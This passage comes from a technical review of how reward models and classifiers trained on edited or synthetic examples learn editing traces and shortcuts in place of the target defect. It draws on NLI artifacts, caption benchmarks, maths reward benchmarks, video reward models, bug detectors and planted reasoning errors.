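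In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It had no way to judge whether they followed from the premises, yet it chose the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label would have been right about 35% of the time.

The workers' habits explain much of this. They often wrote a false hypothesis by adding a negation, and a possibly true one by adding a purpose or a cause. They contradicted a premise about dogs by writing about cats. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions. The one worked example there replaced "dogs" with "animals", added "outdoors" and included the purpose "to catch a stick", and similar wording turned up throughout the data. An example in an editing prompt could similarly shape thousands of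 corrupted responses.

Models that could read the premises also depended on these clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested was right on 93.4% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved, but only 72.7% of the others.

### Why minimal edits did not solve the problem

One proposed solution was to edit existing examples as little as possible. If a worker changes only the words that determine the label, the remaining words appear with both labels and should stop predicting either one. Researchers call the result counterfactually augmented data. The reasoning is the same as for corrupted responses. However, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust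 to difficult cases.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation based on a simplified model. Each example has robust features, whose relation to the label never changes, and spurious features, whose relation to the label can change. An edit shifts the robust features by $z_r$ and the spurious ones by $z_s$. The ideal edit moves all the robust features to the opposite class and leaves the spurious ones unchanged ($z_s = 0$). A linear model trained on the originals and edits together then gives the spurious features a weight of exactly zero. An editing trace makes $z_s$ nonzero, so this guarantee no longer applies.

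Joshi and He analyze edits that are too narrow. If an edit changes only some of the robust features, the unchanged ones stop predicting the label, and the model learns to discount them too. With the robust features' total squared signal scaled to 1, they prove that edited data gives worse results than no edits if the edited features account for less than about 0.77 of that total. By the same logic, a reward model trained only on fabricated citations could become worse at noticing real citations that don't support the claim.

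They then trained a language model, RoBERTa, on SNLI data with one type of edit at a time. After training on inserted words, it correctly classified 79.3% of new insertions but only 67.8% of word replacements and 55.0% of negations. Training on the same number of ordinary examples gave 74.9%, 75.2% and 69.3%, respectively. Human editors also left traces. Negation words were even more concentrated in false hypotheses in the edited data than in the original. On a test with misleading negation words, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 49.6%.

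### A theorem that needs perfect edits

Srivastava and colleagues developed Crome, a method that trains reward models on edited responses and on tie pairs, which are pairs of responses labeled equally good. They also proved a theorem about how well edits can separate quality from everything else.

Suppose a response has $k$ causal attributes, which determine its quality, and $\ell$ spurious attributes, which don't. Each is either $+1$ or $-1$. The true reward depends only on the causal attributes, individually and in pairs, with coefficients $\theta$. The learned reward can also include terms for the spurious ones. Each of $m$ edits flips one randomly chosen causal attribute. The learner knows the exact difference in true reward for each edit, and finds the coefficients with the smallest total absolute size that reproduce all the differences. With high probability, its estimate $\hat\theta$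 satisfies

$$\|\theta - \hat\theta\|_2 \le c_3\,\|\theta_{I-\mathcal{N}}\|_1\left(\frac{4}{k} + \sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

Here $I$ is the set of non-zero true coefficients, $\mathcal{N}$ contains the $c_2k$ largest of them, and $c_2$ and $c_3$ are constants. If $\mathcal{N}$ includes every non-zero coefficient, the error is zero. The number of spurious attributes appears only inside a logarithm, so even thousands of unknown ones would have little effect.

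The bound shows how the error scales, but it isn't a practical guarantee. Srivastava and colleagues use five causal attributes in their experiments, and with the constants in the proof, the bound for that many is larger than the error from setting every coefficient to zero.

The theorem also depends on two assumptions about the edits:

- **The edit is an ideal counterfactual.** It flips one causal attribute, holds the other causal attributes at their original values, and leaves everything that doesn't depend on the flipped attribute as it was.
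- **No spurious attribute descends from a causal one.** Changing the quality of a response therefore never changes its spurious attributes.

Together they keep the spurious attributes identical in the original and the edited response. A feature that never differs within a pair can't explain why one response is better, so the learner gives it no weight.

An editing trace violates both assumptions. It is an extra change, so the edit isn't an ideal counterfactual. It also appears because the editing model changed a causal attribute, so in the training data it behaves like a descendant of that attribute.

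Suppose that five causal attributes each have a true coefficient of 1, that every edit makes one of them worse, and that every edit leaves the same trace. The coefficients in the correct solution have a total size of 5. A single coefficient of 1 on the trace reproduces every reward difference equally well, with a total size of 1. The learner in the theorem would therefore put all its weight on the trace and none on the causal attributes.

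Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a language model can only approximate the ideal edit and that some spurious attributes will change along with the causal ones. In one of their examples, the editing model made an answer about global warming less concise but also changed its tone by opening with "Sure, I can definitely help you with that!" They use the tie pairs to counteract such changes.

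### When the reward model learns the defect anyway

The worked example also shows how weak a trace must be before the defect cue takes over. The last column of the table compares the initial growth of the defect weight with its growth once the trace has its best weight.

| Trace points to the worse response in | Best trace weight | Accuracy on similar pairs | Slowdown of the defect cue |
|---|---|---|---|
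| 98% of pairs | 3.89 | 98% | 13 times |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | 2.8 times |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 60% | 0.41 | 70% | Almost none |

The slowdown shrinks quickly as the trace becomes less reliable, but the trace still determines the order until it is less reliable than the defect cue.

Varied traces should help as well. If the editing model uses ten citation formats instead of one, each appears in fewer pairs, while the defect is present in all of them. Joshi and He found that, with the number of examples fixed, models trained on more types of edit did better on a different dataset, which gives some support for variety. But one editing model may use the same vocabulary with all ten formats, and that vocabulary would remain a reliable cue.

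**Some defects are easy enough to detect that they can outweigh the trace.** If the defect cue were right in 99% of pairs, its best weight would be 4.60, and it would outweigh the trace whenever the two disagreed. A capable model might detect a wrong sum in a short calculation this reliably, but probably not a fabricated trial with a plausible author and result.

A stronger pretrained model should detect more defects easily, but the evidence is mixed. After training on the edited SNLI data, RoBERTa reached 70.0% on a different dataset, compared with 60.2% for BERT, an earlier model with less pretraining. But RoBERTa reached 73.8% after training on ordinary examples instead. Pretrained models can also learn shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe how BERT beat chance on a test of argument comprehension by detecting words such as "not". A stronger model may also be better at recognising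 the editing model's style.

Natural pairs, in which neither response was edited by a model, are a more direct solution because the trace can't reduce their loss. Suppose one training pair in ten is natural and the defect cue is right in 70% of those as well. Once the trace weight has reached 3.89, the natural pairs contribute more to the gradient on the defect weight than all the other pairs combined, and the total gradient on that weight more than doubles. RMBoost's edited pairs worked best when combined with human-rated ones, which fits this account, though the combined dataset was also larger. The natural pairs must contain the target defect, however, because pairs that differ only in politeness would teach the reward model nothing about fabricated citations.

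## Why can held-out accuracy be high when the defect has not been learned?

Developers usually set aside a random share of their preference pairs before training and test the reward model on them. In the citation example, the same editing model wrote the corrupted responses in both the training and test pairs, so a reward model that relies on the brackets does equally well on both.

A larger test set doesn't help. With 10,000 held-out pairs, an accuracy of 98% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, so the developers know precisely how well the reward model performs on this editing model's work. They still don't know how well it performs on citations that the policy makes up. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt on the same side of the split is good practice, because it prevents the reward model from being tested on responses it memorised in training, but the same editing model still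 made the edits on both sides.

Developers who select the training run with the highest held-out accuracy can even end up with the wrong reward model. They would keep the trace-following model from the worked example, which scores 98%, and discard one that used only the defect cue, which scores 70%. The discarded model is at least as good at detecting the policy's own fabrications as the one they kept.

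### Blind baselines

A blind baseline is a predictor that lacks the information needed to judge the defect. Its accuracy shows how often one can guess the label correctly without that information. For example, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on SNLI hypotheses without the premises.

For the citation data, developers could replace the author names and year in every citation with placeholders, so that nothing in the text indicates whether the cited work exists. They could then train a small classifier on the masked training pairs and test it on the masked held-out pairs. If the classifier scored 98%, a reward model's 98% on the original pairs would be no evidence that the reward model can detect fabrication.

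Accuracy is therefore easier to interpret against the blind baseline than against 50%. If $A$ is the reward model's accuracy and $B$ is the baseline's, then

$$s = \frac{A-B}{1-B}$$

is the share of the baseline's errors that the reward model eliminates, on balance. A reward model with an accuracy of 98.5% seems nearly perfect when $B$ is 50%, since $s$ is 0.97. When $B$ is 98%, $s$ is only 0.25. On 1,000 test pairs, that is 15 errors instead of 20, and a difference of five pairs could easily be luck.

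However, a blind baseline shows only that a shortcut is available in the data. A reward model with the same accuracy might still be judging the defect. The baseline's accuracy may also come from something other than a trace. In *Personalized RewardBench*, for example, the label depends on what a particular user wants, but the main test gave the reward models only the question and the responses, without the user's profile. The best of them still chose correctly in 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject.

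The benchmark's designers attribute this to an overlap between personal requirements and general preferences, and their human ratings support that explanation. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in each pair, but raters gave the preferred ones about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others between 4.3 and 4.6. A reward model can therefore predict the label partly from ordinary quality. Ordinary quality isn't an editing trace, but its influence makes 76% on this benchmark weak evidence that a model can judge what a particular user wants.

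### Captions that nobody needed a picture to judge

Research on image-text models demonstrates blind baselines most clearly. CLIP models score how well a caption fits an image. To test whether the scores reflect how objects, attributes and relations combine, researchers gave the models an image with its true caption and one or more false ones. They made the false captions with simple rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words, or added a negation.

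Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *SUGARCREPE* that many of the false captions were absurd or ungrammatical. A caption such as "The grass is eating the horse" can be rejected without seeing the picture. They had two text-only models, one that estimates how plausible a statement is and one that checks grammar, each choose the caption it scored highest. On nine of ten tasks from three benchmarks, the better of the two beat all 17 CLIP models. The table shows five of the tasks, including the exception. Some of these five offer more than two captions, so guessing would score below 50%.

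| Task | Better text-only model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8% | 32.7% |
| ARO, shuffled words (COCO captions) | 74.3% | 44.9% |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6% | 63.4% |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7% | 77.0% |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5% | 87.9% |

Hsieh and colleagues then built a replacement benchmark, SugarCrepe. ChatGPT wrote the false captions, with instructions to keep them sensible and fluent, and people removed any that happened to be true of the image. A final step, adversarial refinement, balanced what was left:

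1. For each example, subtract the false caption's plausibility score from the true caption's, and do the same for grammar. Each difference lies between −1 and 1.
2. Plot the examples on a square with one difference on each axis, and divide the square into 100 × 100 cells.
3. Match each cell with its mirror image, where both differences have the opposite sign.
4. Discard examples at random from the fuller cell until both contain the same number.

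Each remaining example in which the true caption is more plausible now has a counterpart in which the false caption is more plausible by about the same amount. On the final 7,512 examples, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50% for every type of edit.

SugarCrepe also tested what CLIP models learn from rule-made false captions, an experiment that closely resembles training a reward model on corrupted responses. The researchers fine-tuned a CLIP model with false captions from a single rule, then tested it on new captions from that rule and on the nearest equivalent in SugarCrepe. Each cell gives the accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, followed by the accuracy after fine-tuning with the false captions.

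| Rule used in training | New captions from the same rule | Nearest type in SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| Swap two words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| Add a negation | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The models improved by 17 to 38 points on captions generated by the same rule as in training, but by at most about 5 points on SugarCrepe. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to exploit the artefacts. The negation row is the most striking but the hardest to interpret, because SugarCrepe has no negations and its nearest type adds an object or attribute. The other two rows compare the same type of edit across both tests, and they show small real gains that the same-rule test exaggerated about fivefold.

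### Fluent captions had traces too

Fluent, model-written captions and adversarial refinement have not solved the problem. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, surveyed 17 benchmarks of this kind, including SugarCrepe, and found that blind methods still performed about as well as CLIP on several of them.

Their simplest method uses LLaMA2-13B, a language model, to calculate how probable each caption is as a piece of text. For a caption $C$ with tokens $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the score is

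$$\log P(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

Every term in the sum is negative, so longer captions tend to score lower. Dividing the sum by $n$ removes most of this effect and leaves a measure of how natural the caption sounds. On SugarCrepe examples with an added object, the sum picked the true caption 92.0% of the time and the average only 16.3%. The sum succeeds because adding an object makes the false caption longer. Reversing the average's choices would pick the true caption 83.7% of the time, so these false captions usually sound more natural per token than the true ones.

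Across all seven types of edit, the sum scored 70.9% and a standard CLIP model scored 72.9%. A captioning model fine-tuned on COCO, the source of SugarCrepe's true captions, scored 82.4% with no image at test time. The best of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested averaged slightly less, at 81.9%. Methods that use no image also beat the standard CLIP model on two other benchmarks, 79.2% to 71.6% on VL-CheckList and 65.4% to 64.0% on VALSE.

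Adversarial refinement failed here because it balanced the scores of only two text-only models. Udandarao and colleagues gave the refined captions to several others:

| Text-only model | Average accuracy on SugarCrepe |
|---|---|
| The grammar model used in the refinement | 52.7% |
| Two models from the same family, trained for other tasks | 67.8% and 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL, a larger language model | 79.5% |

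A blind baseline is a lower bound on how guessable the labels are. Even if a check of length and formatting predicts the labels with only 50% accuracy, a large reward model may still find a trace that the check missed. A blind predictor about as capable as the reward model, such as the same pretrained model fine-tuned on masked pairs, gives developers a more useful estimate.

### Different authors in a maths benchmark

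SugarCrepe's true captions came from people and its false ones from ChatGPT. Similarly, in the maths part of RewardBench, people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 without alignment training wrote the incorrect ones. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) criticised this design in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*. People often skip steps in written solutions and language models usually don't, so a reward model can tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones without checking the maths.

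Their alternative, RewardMATH, changes both the correct and the incorrect solutions. GPT-4 rewrites each human solution step by step, so the correct solution is also written by a model. The reward model then has to score it above nine incorrect solutions from a variety of models.

*AceMath* (2024) describes accuracy on the original maths pairs as saturated at over 95%, while most reward models reached about 30% or less on RewardMATH. These figures exaggerate the drop, because guessing gives 50% on a pair but 10% on a set of ten. If a reward model won each comparison 95% of the time, and the nine comparisons were independent, it would win all nine $0.95^9 = 63\%$ of the time. The harder format therefore explains about half of the drop from 95% to 30%, and the rest must have another cause, such as the change of authors.

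The models' ranking also changed, which a harder format alone would not explain as easily. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b was among the best reward models on RewardBench, but on RewardMATH it did worse than Beaver-7b-v2.0-reward, which had come last on RewardBench. Internlm2-7b-reward came first on RewardMATH.

The new ranking was also a better guide to how the reward models performed when policies were optimised against them. In best-of-$n$ selection, the true quality of the answers chosen by Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b fell quickly as $n$ grew. Reward models with higher RewardMATH scores tended to produce better policies and less overoptimisation, whereas RewardBench scores were only weakly related to either. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), published the same month, similarly found that accuracy in general had a positive but weak correlation with policy performance, and that reward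 models with similar accuracy could lead to different policies.

RewardMATH changed the authors and the number of comparisons at the same time. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, separated the two. They tested 14 reward models with 16 benchmark designs and compared the results with a measure of overoptimisation,

$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx}$$

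where $x$ is the distance from the initial policy, $k$ is the largest distance tested, $f$ is the true reward (here, whether the selected answer is correct) and $g$ is the reward model's own score. If the two curves coincide, $\gamma$ is zero. The last column of the table gives $r^2$, the share of the variation in $\gamma$ between reward models that the benchmark score accounts for.

| Correct answer | Incorrect answers | $r^2$ |
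|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One from the unaligned GPT-4 (RewardBench's design) | 0.03 |
| Written by a person | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the unaligned GPT-4 | 0.18 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer, in different styles | 0.21 |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

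Having GPT-4o rewrite the correct answer, with everything else the same, raised $r^2$ from 0.25 to 0.82. Using nine incorrect answers instead of one raised it further, to 0.94. Part of the original mismatch was length, since the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407.

Having the same model write the correct and incorrect answers wasn't enough on its own. When GPT-4o wrote both, $r^2$ was only 0.21, perhaps because three versions of one mistake cover few of the errors that a policy might make. The figures come from 14 reward models and one policy, and the benchmark designs use the same maths problems used to measure $\gamma$. The exact values may therefore not carry over, although a second policy gave the same overall pattern.

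### Video reward models that learned constructed edits

RewardBench and RewardMATH test reward models that others had already trained. Finding out what a reward model learns from constructed pairs requires training one on them and then testing it on ordinary pairs. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for reward models that score generated videos.

They first examined three existing benchmarks in which people had compared videos from different generators. Their blind baseline used only the names of the two generators that had made the videos. For each pair, it chose the generator that had won more of the comparisons between those two outside the test portion. The table compares it with VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences.

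| Benchmark | Generators | Generator names only | VideoReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2% | 50.6% |

Some generators make better videos than others, so knowing which generator made a video is legitimate evidence of its quality, unlike brackets around a citation. But a reward model can score well on these benchmarks by recognising the generator, without judging the property that people were asked about. The nine reward models in the study ranked in the same order on GenAI-Bench as on a test of telling a strong generator from a weaker one.

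VideoReward also seems to have learned a ranking of generators from its training data. On VBench-2.0, it scored the two generators from its training data higher than people did, and the two new ones lower. People preferred videos from Sora, one of the new generators, in 61.9% of comparisons, but VideoReward's scores implied 47.9%. Li and colleagues note that, with only four generators, such a pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. Text reward models have a milder tendency of this kind. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that they slightly favour responses from the language model they were built on, even after accounting for their training data.

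Li and colleagues made pairs by changing one property of a generated video and labelling the original as better, so that the labels would not depend on the generator. They set three conditions for an edit. Viewers must be able to perceive the change and must prefer the original. The edit must change only the target property. The result must look like plausible generator output, without an artefact that a reward model could easily exploit.

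The third condition, plausibility, in effect rules out editing traces, and it has the least evidence. Raters compared 45 pairs for each edit to check perceptibility. To check confinement, they compared single frames from 45 pairs in which a generator had redrawn the motion, and judged the frames equally good in 41 pairs. The study reports no separate test of plausibility. Three of the eight edits are also unconfined by design, because they replace the whole video with one from a weaker generator.

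IsoVRBench contains 1,000 pairs for each edit. Li and colleagues made another 160,000 pairs with the same edits and trained two reward models on them. IsoVRM-Q2 started from a general image-text model that had not been trained as a reward model, and IsoVRM-VR started from VideoReward. The table shows IsoVRM-Q2's results on the benchmark, where all the prompts were new to it.

| Edit | Best existing reward model | People | IsoVRM-Q2 |
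|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle six segments of the video | 60.8% | 100% | 84.9% |
| Hold frames so that motion stutters | 71.6% | 93% | at least 99% |
| Redraw the motion between fixed frames | 84.7% | 100% | at least 99% |
| Change one attribute in the prompt | 78.9% | 98% | 86.8% |
| Generate with 8 refinement steps instead of 50 | 80.5% | 84% | at least 99% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | 76.3% | 98% | at least 99% |
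| Weaker generator | 89.6% | 98% | at least 99% |
| Weakest generator | 81.6% | 100% | at least 99% |

IsoVRM-VR also reached at least 99% on the same six edits. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, this evaluation tests new prompts but not new edits, so it has the same weakness as a random split.

In the row for refinement steps, people agreed with the constructed label in 84% of pairs, while both reward models agreed with it in at least 99%. The reward models may be better at detecting a slight loss of quality, and ties counted against the human raters. But the models may also have learned a statistical trace of the shorter process that is unrelated to what viewers care about. Other rows may contain such traces too. The redrawn motion used 30 refinement steps where the original used 50, and in the last three rows the weaker generator always produced the losing side of the pair.

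### How much carried over to human judgements

On pairs that people had labelled, the accuracy of the two new reward models ranged from 60% to 73%.

| Benchmark | IsoVRM-Q2 (constructed pairs) | IsoVRM-VR (human labels, then constructed pairs) | VideoReward (human labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 71.5% | 73.3% | 73.2% |
| GenAI-Bench | 67.9% | 68.2% | 69.9% |
| VBench-2.0 | 60.1% | 63.5% | 56.3% |
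| MJ-Bench-Video | 61.2% | 69.0% | 66.4% |

(VideoReward's score on VBench-2.0 is higher here than in the earlier table because this comparison uses a larger set of pairs.)

If IsoVRM-Q2 had learned only the traces of the eight edits, it should have scored about 50% on these unedited videos. It did clearly better on the two largest sets, and it beat VideoReward on VBench-2.0 without training on any human preferences. It also wasn't mainly recognising weak generators, because when the researchers left out the three edits that substitute a generator, accuracy fell by only 1.9 points on VideoGen-RewardBench, 1.6 on GenAI-Bench and 0.5 on MJ-Bench-Video. It must have learned something about video quality from the remaining edits.

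Still, the gap between 99% and these scores is large. IsoVRM-Q2 trailed VideoReward on three of the four benchmarks, although the difference on MJ-Bench-Video was six pairs out of only 116. On VideoGen-RewardBench and GenAI-Bench, it scored about 6 points below the baseline that used only the generators' names. Human preferences between whole videos depend on many properties, and people disagree about them, so even a perfect judge of the eight edited properties would score well below 99%. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much the reward model relies on traces.

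Li and colleagues then trained a video generator with each reward model. Raters compared the results on 80 prompts in three rounds and preferred the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 to the one trained with VideoReward in 56.2% of 240 decisions. A reward model that responded only to traces would be unlikely to improve a generator in ways that people notice.

But the preference is weak evidence. The 240 decisions cover only 80 prompts, and even if they were all independent, 56.2% would be just under two standard errors from an even split. On average, two rounds agreed on 63.3% of these comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Across all the comparisons among the three trained generators, agreement was lower, at 59.4%, with a kappa of 0.18. The automatic scores on VBench-2.0 were also close, at 49.8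 for the generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 and 49.0 for the one trained with VideoReward. Without one of the 18 categories, consistency between camera angles, the generator trained with VideoReward would be ahead.

### When a score of 99% is informative

The IsoVRM reward models probably learned some real quality and some traces, and their scores on familiar edits can't show the proportions. Bayes' rule explains why. Suppose, for simplicity, that a reward model relies either on the defect or on the trace. After it scores 99% on held-out pairs, the odds are

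$$\frac{P(\text{defect} \mid 99\%)}{P(\text{trace} \mid 99\%)} = \frac{P(\text{defect})}{P(\text{trace})} \times \frac{P(99\% \mid \text{defect})}{P(99\% \mid \text{trace})}$$

If the defect is easy to detect and the trace is reliable, both probabilities in the last fraction are close to 1. The score then barely changes the odds, so it is not evidence that the reward model learned either the defect or a shortcut.

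The score is informative when one of those probabilities is low. If a strong blind baseline gets only 55%, a reward model is unlikely to reach 99% by using the trace, so that score is good evidence that it detects the defect. But a reward model that can't look anything up should often fail to tell a plausible invented trial from a real one, so 99% on the citation pairs should make the developers suspect that it learned the trace. They could check by measuring its accuracy on fabrications that the policy wrote without being asked to, as researchers have tested bug detectors on real bugs.

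## Does skill at spotting planted errors carry over to natural ones?

Bug detectors are models that judge whether a piece of code contains a bug. Real bugs with reliable labels are scarce, so researchers have usually trained and tested detectors on correct programs with artificial bugs inserted. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev, 2022) points out that such detectors scored above 90% on these tests, but fewer than 10% of their warnings were correct when they scanned real software repositories.

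### Rare bugs and unfamiliar bugs

That contrast mixes two effects, which He and colleagues separated. They trained a detector for variable misuse, where code uses the wrong available variable, such as `width` instead of `height`. Half of the training functions were correct, and the other half contained a randomly chosen misuse. The detector was nearly perfect on new functions made the same way.

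The researchers then replaced the inserted bugs in the test set with real ones from GitHub. Precision, the share of warnings that are correct, fell by 7 percentage points. Recall, the share of bugs that the detector finds, fell by 56 points. Because bugs are rare in real repositories, they then added a large amount of correct code, and precision dropped to 3%.

Most of the collapse in precision therefore came from rarity. A related detector in the same study, also trained only on inserted bugs, found 35.4% of 336 real misuses hidden among 61,539 correct functions, with a precision of 3.4%. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the correct functions. On a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct functions, the same detector would have had a precision of

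$$\frac{0.354}{0.354 + 0.054} \approx 87\%$$

Even if it had found every real bug, its precision on the full set would have been only 9%.

The loss of recall matters more for reward models. A preference pair always contains a worse response, so the rarity of defects can't lower pairwise accuracy. But a reward model that misses most natural defects will give the policy's faulty answers the same scores as its sound ones.

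He and colleagues attribute the lost recall to a mismatch between inserted and real bugs. They did not test what the detectors had learned instead. A bug inserted by swapping in a random variable often uses one that no programmer would confuse with the right one, so the detectors may have learned to flag implausible code.

Harder artificial bugs did not solve the problem by themselves. BugLab, an earlier method, trains a second model to choose which bugs to insert. With one type of network, BugLab's bugs mostly made the detector raise more alarms. The share of real misuses it flagged rose from 36% to 51%, but the share it also located correctly stayed at about 15%.

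### What a few hundred real bugs changed

The remedy was to train the detector in two phases, first on about 147,000 inserted misuses and the same number of correct functions, then on 626 real misuses among 118,888 correct functions. The researchers did the same for wrong operators, such as `<` where the programmer needed `<=`, and compared several alternatives on real bugs.

| Training | Variable misuse: precision / recall | Wrong operator: precision / recall |
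|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs only | 3.4% / 35.4% | 9.7% / 49.1% |
| Real bugs only | 0% / 0% | 47.7% / 25.9% |
| Inserted and real bugs mixed together | 5.7% / 24.1% | 13.0% / 41.6% |
| Inserted bugs, then inserted bugs among much correct code | 35.6% / 6.3% | 26.9% / 5.9% |
| Inserted bugs, then real bugs among much correct code | 64.8% / 13.7% | 52.3% / 44.0% |

The last two rows have the same proportion of buggy code in the second phase and differ only in whether the bugs in that phase are real. Using real bugs roughly doubled precision and recall for variable misuse. For wrong operators, it doubled precision and raised recall more than sevenfold. This is the study's clearest evidence that the inserted bugs lacked something the detectors needed.

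Mixing real and inserted bugs in a single phase worked badly, probably because real bugs made up only about 0.4% of the buggy functions for variable misuse. The earlier calculation used a far larger share, one natural pair in ten. The inserted bugs were still useful, because without them the detector for variable misuse never issued a warning.

He and colleagues also ran the final detectors on repositories outside the training data and inspected 100 warnings for each bug type. Of the variable-misuse warnings, 50 were bugs, 10 were minor quality problems and 40 were false alarms. Of the wrong-operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 were quality problems, mostly comparisons that work but break Python's conventions. Developers had corrected such comparisons in the real training data, so some of the large gain for operators came from learning what developers choose to fix.

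### Models that caught planted mistakes but missed their own

The random-insertion results could simply mean that the artificial bugs were of the wrong types. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, studied a case where that explanation largely fails. They wanted to teach small language models, not reward models, to notice and correct mistakes in their own step-by-step reasoning without reinforcement learning.

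The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-1B to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, they trained one copy of each model on correct worked solutions only and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors.

A program planted each error by replacing a correct step with a wrong one. For example, it changed the sum of 9,872 and 86,380 from 96,252 to 106,252, a mistake in carrying. It then added the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. Training rewarded the model for predicting the admission and the correction but skipped the wrong step, so the model would not learn to make errors.

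Wu and colleagues designed the program to imitate real mistakes. They examined two models' multiplication errors, defined six types, and adjusted how often each occurred. Half of the planted errors in addition steps were carrying mistakes, and the rest altered digits or added a random number. In Sudoku, half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and the rest filled a cell that still had more than one possible number.

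To test the models, the researchers cut each solution off right after its error and asked the model to continue. They counted the error as recognised if the model's next step was to admit it. The natural errors came from the copy trained only on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
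| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the best case, recognizing an error didn't reliably lead to correcting it. Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy by less than 5 points in multiplication. In Sudoku it added about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but nothing for gemma-3.

Wu and colleagues checked whether their program for planting errors missed the errors that models make naturally. They took 100 multiplication solutions with a natural error from each model and generated 10,000 planted errors for the same step. The planted errors included a character-for-character match for 95.3% of Qwen2.5's errors, 99.0% of gemma-3's and 96.0% of Llama-3.2's. Training included about 100,000 wrong steps, so missing error types can't explain the gap in multiplication. The researchers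 did not run this check for Sudoku, which had the largest reported drop.

The difficulty of checking doesn't explain the gap either. Checking a multiplication can be as hard as doing it, but a Sudoku move is easy to check against the rules, and the gap persisted in Sudoku. Changing the randomness of the output or the weight on the corrections in training made little difference.

Planted and natural errors also differ in how they relate to their context. The program chose errors without regard to what was difficult for the model at that point, whereas a natural error is a step the model was likely to write. A model could therefore catch nearly all the planted errors by flagging any step it would not have written itself, but this rule would miss most of its own mistakes. Improbability would then be a sign that a step had been replaced, much like an editing trace. Consistent with this account,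 when a model acknowledged a mistake but failed to correct it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again. But Wu and colleagues leave the mechanism open, and they did not isolate any trace as the cause.

The researchers also tried prompting language models to write more realistic errors. The models often admitted in the text that they were making a mistake, or made errors that looked implausible. Such an admission is the plainest kind of editing trace. The researchers suggest that carefully chosen examples in the prompt might help, but that writing them begins to resemble building a program to plant errors.

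### Reading an error as an outsider

A reward model reads someone else's text, whereas these models were continuing their own solutions, and that difference can matter. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave 14 language models identical errors, sometimes in the user's message and sometimes at the start of the model's own reply. On average, the models were 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error appeared to be their own. This effect can't explain the gap that Wu and colleagues found, because their planted and natural errors both appeared in the model's own solution.

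Tsui then took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the errors were probably beyond the models' knowledge, so the figure is a lower limit on how many they could have caught. Still, presenting a model's error as someone else's is often not enough for the model to catch it. Developers commonly start a reward model from the same pretrained model as the policy, so the reward model may also fail to detect the policy's mistakes.

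### Process reward models trained on constructed errors

Results for reward models themselves are more encouraging. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) trained models to score each step of a logical argument. They start with a chain of formal deductions that a program has verified and corrupt one step, for instance by treating "either A or B, but not both" as though it allowed both. The program then recalculates everything that follows from the corrupted step and applies a check suited to the type of error. For most types, the check confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

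A language model then turns the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary prose. Both versions use the same characters and background, so that they differ mainly in their reasoning. In one pair, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the corrupted version draws a conclusion before establishing a fact that the conclusion depends on.

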